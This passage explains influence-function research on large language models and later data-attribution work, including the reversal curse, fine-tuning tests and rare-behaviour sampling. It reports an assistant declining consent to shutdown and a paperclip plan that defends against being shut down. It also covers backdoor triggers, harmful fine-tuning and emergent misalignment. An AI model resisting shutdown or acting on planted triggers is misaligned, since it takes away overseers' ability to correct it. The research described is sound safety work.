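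They compared both methods with the PBRF on small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were clearly better than comparing gradients without accounting for curvature. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of the top 50 passages from EK-FAC contained relevant keywords, against 10 of the top 50 from comparing gradients. Grosse said in his talk that the team had first thought of EK-FAC as "a kind of naive baseline", too fast to be accurate.

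The other obstacle was the training data. Computing a gradient for every passage takes about as much computation as training the model, which at the time cost millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. The team first tried TF-IDF, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 passages and computed influences only for those. This filter discarded passages related to the query in meaning but not in wording, which were the ones they most wanted to find. Grosse said the bias made the approach unworkable.

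The filtered passages helped Grosse and his colleagues decide how much unfiltered text to search. They estimated how many random passages they would need to find ten as influential as the filtered top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they searched at least 10 million.

To make this practical, they shared the work between queries. A training passage's gradient is the same whatever the query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with many queries and discard it. That requires holding all the query gradients in memory, and each is about as large as the part of the model under study. The team compressed each query gradient matrix to rank 32, storing it as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression hardly changed the influence scores. The paper says that hundreds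 of compressed queries fit in memory, and Grosse described running them in batches of about 50.

### What influenced the models

The team studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were conversations with an early version of Anthropic's assistant.

Grosse and his coauthors did not know in advance whether a handful of passages would dominate each response or every passage would contribute a little, and the result was in between. The strongest influences roughly followed a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Yet no single passage mattered much. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, influences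 above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1, the value that would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7.

This suggests that the assistant's typical responses were not copies of particular passages. The method can detect copying, at least in obvious cases. When the team used six famous passages as queries, including the Gettysburg Address, the top results always contained the exact text. The team found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary answers.

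The most consistent finding was that larger models drew on text related to the query in more abstract ways. One query was a school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, the top result was a legal document about clips in an elevator accident, excluding several higher-ranked passages of repeated junk tokens. For the largest model, the top result was a worked trigonometry problem, followed by a passage that calculates the average number of friends in a group.

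Another query was a request for the assistant to plan the production of many paperclips while thinking like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The top result for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. For the largest model, almost all the top results were articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and many discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Grosse said that the same request about staplers did not produce this kind of answer, which is good evidence that the model had learned a particular story about paperclips.

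Simple facts were an exception, since even the smallest model's top passages often contained the right answer. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also found that token overlap dominated in a smaller model, with 2.8 billion parameters, though the search covered only 400 passages.

The team also found influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence again. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. For one of the two queries, Grosse described the influence in the largest model as just as strong across languages as within English.

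The team chose these examples after setting aside passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens. Those passages usually looked irrelevant, but the team did not know whether their high influence was an error or a real effect. Some of the examples were not the top result, and the paperclip article, for instance, ranked fourth. But crowdworkers who read the top passages for seven queries, with no other information about the experiment, found most of them relevant.

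### The shutdown dialogue

The query most relevant to alignment was a conversation in which a person told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant replied that it enjoyed living and learning and did not consent.

For the smallest model, the influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise unrelated to the subject. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel in which a spacecraft's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay and one of them suspects that it is lonely. The second, which didn't involve AI, was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages seem to involve a wish to survive.

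Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was probably imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, at a fairly high level of abstraction. They found no passages about complex plans, which they would have expected if the response had come from planning. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many passages that no single one stands out. Imitation is the simpler explanation, but it isn't entirely reassuring because, as Grosse pointed out, whatever a model writes affects what it writes next. An expressed wish to avoid shutdown could therefore influence its later actions. The finding also fits his 2024 argument about rogue AI.

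### Word order

The team was surprised that the influential passages for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. Only the name counted as the response in this query. That order might have been more common in the training data, so the team wrote their own passages about an invented fact: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff."

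Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. When they put the name first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia"), some influence remained, but deleting everything after the name didn't change it, so all of it came from the name itself rather than the fact that he was president.

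The same thing happened with translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the order of each pair was reversed, the influence fell to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for a Mandarin-only passage.

As a possible mechanism, the team suggested that a network uses its lower layers to represent the words it has already processed and its upper layers to form detailed predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name changes how the lower layers represent him, but does not directly help the upper layers produce his name as an answer.

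### Limits of the study

The study covered only pre-training, although the assistant's responses came from a model that had also gone through fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The four models studied were also smaller than the one behind the assistant. The results therefore concern how a response became available to a model, not why the assistant gave that response rather than another. This is a serious gap for alignment. Grosse said that if language models ever started scheming against people, the cause would probably be an unintended consequence of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also harder to analyse with influence functions, because its outcome depends heavily on which of many equally well-fitting solutions the optimizer reaches.

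The team searched ten million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found. They also considered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Because the Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, the method can't capture changes in which several layers have to develop together.

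Finally, the team did not retrain any of the language models to check their findings. The word-order result, for example, concerned small changes around the final weights, and the team acknowledged that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact. Other researchers soon tested this by fine-tuning and found the same failure. A controlled retraining test of the broader assumption, that highly influential passages contain what the model learned, came later. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran one on small models in *Under the Influence* and found that the passages were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

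## Later experiments on data attribution and rare behaviour

### The reversal curse

A month after Grosse and colleagues published their study, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same word-order effect from a very different experiment in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts and then asked the models about those facts. One set of 30 facts always gave a person's name before the description, and another 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further set presented facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts can be stated either way round.

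This did not help. For the description-first facts, the largest version of GPT-3 answered 96.7% of questions correctly if the question also began with the description, but only 0.1% if it began with the name. For the name-first facts, it answered 50.0% correctly if the question began with the name and 0.0% if it began with the description. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Other model sizes, another model family and a larger dataset gave the same result. However, a model can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt.

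The effect also seems to occur with real people. Berglund and his coauthors found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained.

Berglund and colleagues tested fine-tuning because pre-training would have cost too much, and they cite the influence study as evidence that the effect extends to pre-training. They trained models and measured the answers, which the influence study did not do. They also mention that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. The agreement between these different methods is good evidence that influence functions had detected a real feature of how language models learn.

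The cause seems to lie in the training objective. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had some success with a simpler remedy, training on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

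### A negative result from fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested whether three ways of computing influence could find the relevant training examples, and compared them with RepSim, which looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the model.

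One task was to find 20 harmful examples among harmless ones. Fine-tuning on such a mixture raised Llama 2's rate of compliance with harmful test prompts from less than 1% to about 90%. Another task was to match a test question to training examples of the same class, and the last was to find examples containing the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that sets off a planted behaviour. The scores below are for Llama 2 and show how often the top-ranked training example was of the right kind.

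| Task | Three influence methods | RepSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion in a sentence | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Type of sentence transformation | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
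| Backdoor, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, all three influence methods did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 8% of the time. This may be because a few harmless examples with very large gradients ranked near the top for almost every question. Several later studies rescale the gradients to prevent this.

Li and colleagues give three explanations for the poor results. Calculations with the inverse of the curvature matrix are inaccurate for models of this size. The formula also assumes that fine-tuning has converged, and it is unclear whether it has. Most fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

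These results bear less on the 2023 study than the title suggests. The tests did not include EK-FAC, and fine-tuning on at most a thousand or so examples is very different from pre-training on billions of words. The argument about weights also seems too strong, since the influence formula largely discounts changes that don't affect the response. But the convergence problem applies to pre-training too, and the PBRF avoids it without solving it.

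The tasks also define success in a way that favours a similarity search like RepSim, because they treat examples of the same kind as the most influential ones. Even so, one of the three methods traced instructions for insider trading to advice on recycling paper, which is hard to defend. The failure was discouraging because Anthropic had said in 2023 that it was even more excited about extending influence functions to fine-tuning.

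### Following the whole training run

Grosse has co-written papers on several of these weak points. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant to convergence. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works out how the final weights would change if an example had counted for less. It doesn't assume that training converged, but it requires storing the weights from every step. As far as Bae, Lin and colleagues knew, nobody had applied it exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, needs only a handful of saved copies of the weights.

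Suppose an example pushes the weights slightly at one step. Along an axis with curvature h, each later step of gradient descent multiplies what remains of that push by 1 − αh, where α is the learning rate. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the average curvature and the example's average gradient as constant within each one. The pushes from a segment of K steps then form a geometric series, and their total is proportional to the example's gradient times

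(1 − e^(−αKh)) / h

For high curvatures this is close to 1/h, which is what an influence function uses. As the curvature approaches zero, it levels off at αK, while 1/h grows without limit. For example, in a bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1, after 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the expression is 0.01 along the steep axis, the same as 1/h. Along the flat axis it is 0.39 instead of 1, because training has covered only part of the distance to the minimum.

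In each later segment, the effect shrinks by a further factor of e^(−αKh), calculated with that segment's values. Later training therefore erases an example's effect along steep directions but preserves much of it along flat ones. Researchers can use this to estimate what a pre-training example still contributes after fine-tuning, whereas ordinary influence functions cannot separate the stages.

The team tested SOURCE by predicting how models would perform if trained on random halves of the data, and then training those models. Using a single trained model, SOURCE ranked the outcomes more accurately than the other methods on every task. When training lasted only three passes through the data, influence functions were less accurate than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several points during training, but SOURCE was still the most accurate. With six saved copies of the model,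 SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. The largest model tested had only 120 million parameters.

### Cost and randomness

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduced the computation needed for the search. The 2023 method recomputed every training gradient for each new batch of queries. Storing the gradients would avoid this, but each one has as many entries as the model has weights. Earlier researchers had compressed gradients by multiplying them by a large matrix. For a model with 8 billion parameters, compressing each gradient to about 4,000 numbers this way would require a matrix of about 128 terabytes.

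Choe's team, which included Grosse, used the same Kronecker structure that K-FAC relies on. Their method, LoGra, shrinks the two short vectors behind each token's gradient before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. Its matrices take up only about one gigabyte. A program can save the compressed gradients to disk once and answer each later query by comparing vectors. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth of the graphics memory. Its accuracy was competitive in retraining tests on small models. For the large model, Choe and colleagues only judged whether the top-ranked passages resembled the model's output, which is weak evidence of influence.

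Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example would change that distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, the data point with the largest overall effect was one whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The researchers found similar examples among images of handwritten digits, and retraining confirmed the predicted effects.

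Mlodozeniec, Grosse and colleagues also prove that under certain assumptions unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function formula as training gets longer, even if the loss has many minima. This helps explain why the formula can work when the assumptions in its usual derivation are false. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) builds on SOURCE and deals with errors in the curvature calculation, the first of Li's explanations.

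### Checking attributions by retraining

Studies from 2026 have traced some errors in data attribution to simple causes. Methods that follow the training run usually assume plain SGD, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one such method for AdamW and compared its predictions with the results of leaving an example out of a training step. In one setting with GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73. Accuracy was worse at high learning rates and for examples used long before the end of training, which is discouraging for tracing a behaviour to early pre-training data.

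The claim that influential passages can be related to a response in abstract ways was harder to test. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without sentences that had a certain property, then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For their largest model, the best results were only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. When a fact linked two things, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences in one test mentioned only one of them. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and EK-FAC did not clearly improve on it.

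A sentence can help a model learn a grammatical phenomenon without containing it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" with "his". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences matter. They used EK-FAC to rank about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained new models.

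Those models lost more accuracy than models trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the loss was larger for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was mostly specific to each phenomenon. Removing sentences chosen for sharing words with the test questions lowered accuracy less. These results are probably the best evidence yet that influence functions can detect abstract relationships. But the models had only 67 million parameters, and the largest drops were generally for phenomena they had not learned well in the first place.

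Fine-tuning is the more important case for alignment, and the evidence on it has improved since 2024. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that share. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each comparison.

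Their results are also relevant to the dispute over Li's tests, because they show that a method can be worse at finding examples with the right label and still be good at finding those that affect the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they mixed good and bad advice and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. WildGuard separated the two kinds of advice almost perfectly. EK-FAC separated them less well, but filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's.

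The practical benefit was small, however. A model became misaligned even when trained only on the least influential examples. The influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer could not simply reuse another model's scores. EK-FAC, the tool Grosse had brought over from optimization, was also only slightly better than comparing gradients without correcting for curvature.

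Faster methods may be good enough for some purposes. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks fine-tuning data by its contribution to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and checks the ranking by retraining. It shows that some simple techniques, including one from Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", are first-order approximations of its own measure. It reports that these techniques run over 20 times faster than gradient-based methods, with competitive results when the training data closely resembles the test. But when Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, they found little agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, so a list of influential examples is hard to trust until someone has retrained a model without them.

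### Behaviours nobody has seen yet

Data attribution usually starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme made Grosse a senior fellow to work on two problems that go beyond this. The first is determining which properties of a model have changed because of a stage of training. The second is finding rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or bounding their probability. Developers would need to solve both problems to make safety cases for dangerous models.

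SOURCE can estimate how much the data from one training stage contributed to a known behaviour, but it can't list the behaviours that changed. Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning can reveal some changes, but only on the questions people think to ask.

Rare behaviours are hard to rule out because ordinary testing needs so many samples. If a developer draws n independent responses and none are bad, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad responses is about 3/n. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion responses would therefore take about three billion responses, each of which would need to be checked.

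Grosse's group has worked on more efficient sampling. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) starts from a score φ(s) for each complete response s. If p(s) is the probability that the model writes s, the important quantity is

Z = Σ p(s)φ(s)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. If φ is 1 for a bad response and 0 for any other, Z is the probability of a bad response.

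Sequential Monte Carlo estimates Z by generating many responses in parallel, repeatedly dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. Suppose a bad response requires three unlikely choices in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Ordinary sampling would need about a million responses to find one. With 1,000 parallel responses, about ten will make the first choice. The program copies those until it has 1,000 again, then repeats the process for the second and third choices. Multiplying the three fractions, each about 10 in 1,000, gives an estimate of one in a million after 3,000 partial samples.

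The difficulty is to recognize a promising response before it is finished. That is the job of the "twist" functions, which ideally give the expected final score of a response from its first few words:

ψ(s₁, …, sₜ) ≈ E[φ(s) | s₁, …, sₜ]

The model learns these twist functions by comparing the openings of target responses with openings that score highly under the current twists. Good twists make the search far more efficient, but with poor ones it may discard openings that would have led to a bad response.

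To show in a safety case that a behaviour is rare, a developer needs an upper bound on log Z more than an estimate of Z. The estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so it gives a lower bound on log Z. The 2024 paper also provides an upper bound, but this requires an exact sample from the target distribution, which here means a bad response drawn with the right relative probability. Developers are least likely to have such a sample when nobody has ever seen the behaviour. The method therefore seems closer to solving the problem of finding rare behaviours than the problem of ruling them out.

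The group's follow-up, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which Grosse worked on with AI2050 support, presents a method for making bad outputs rarer. Standard reinforcement learning trains a model only on the responses it samples. If one response in 100,000 is bad, a training run that samples 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. The method, RePULSe, trains a separate sampler to look for low-reward responses, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. In a proof of concept, it gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesired outputs than other reinforcement learning methods.

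RePULSe can only reduce the bad outputs that its sampler finds and its reward function recognizes. If the sampler finds fewer after training, the model may have improved, or the remaining bad outputs may be ones the sampler was always unlikely to find. Telling these apart would require a search that wasn't used in training.
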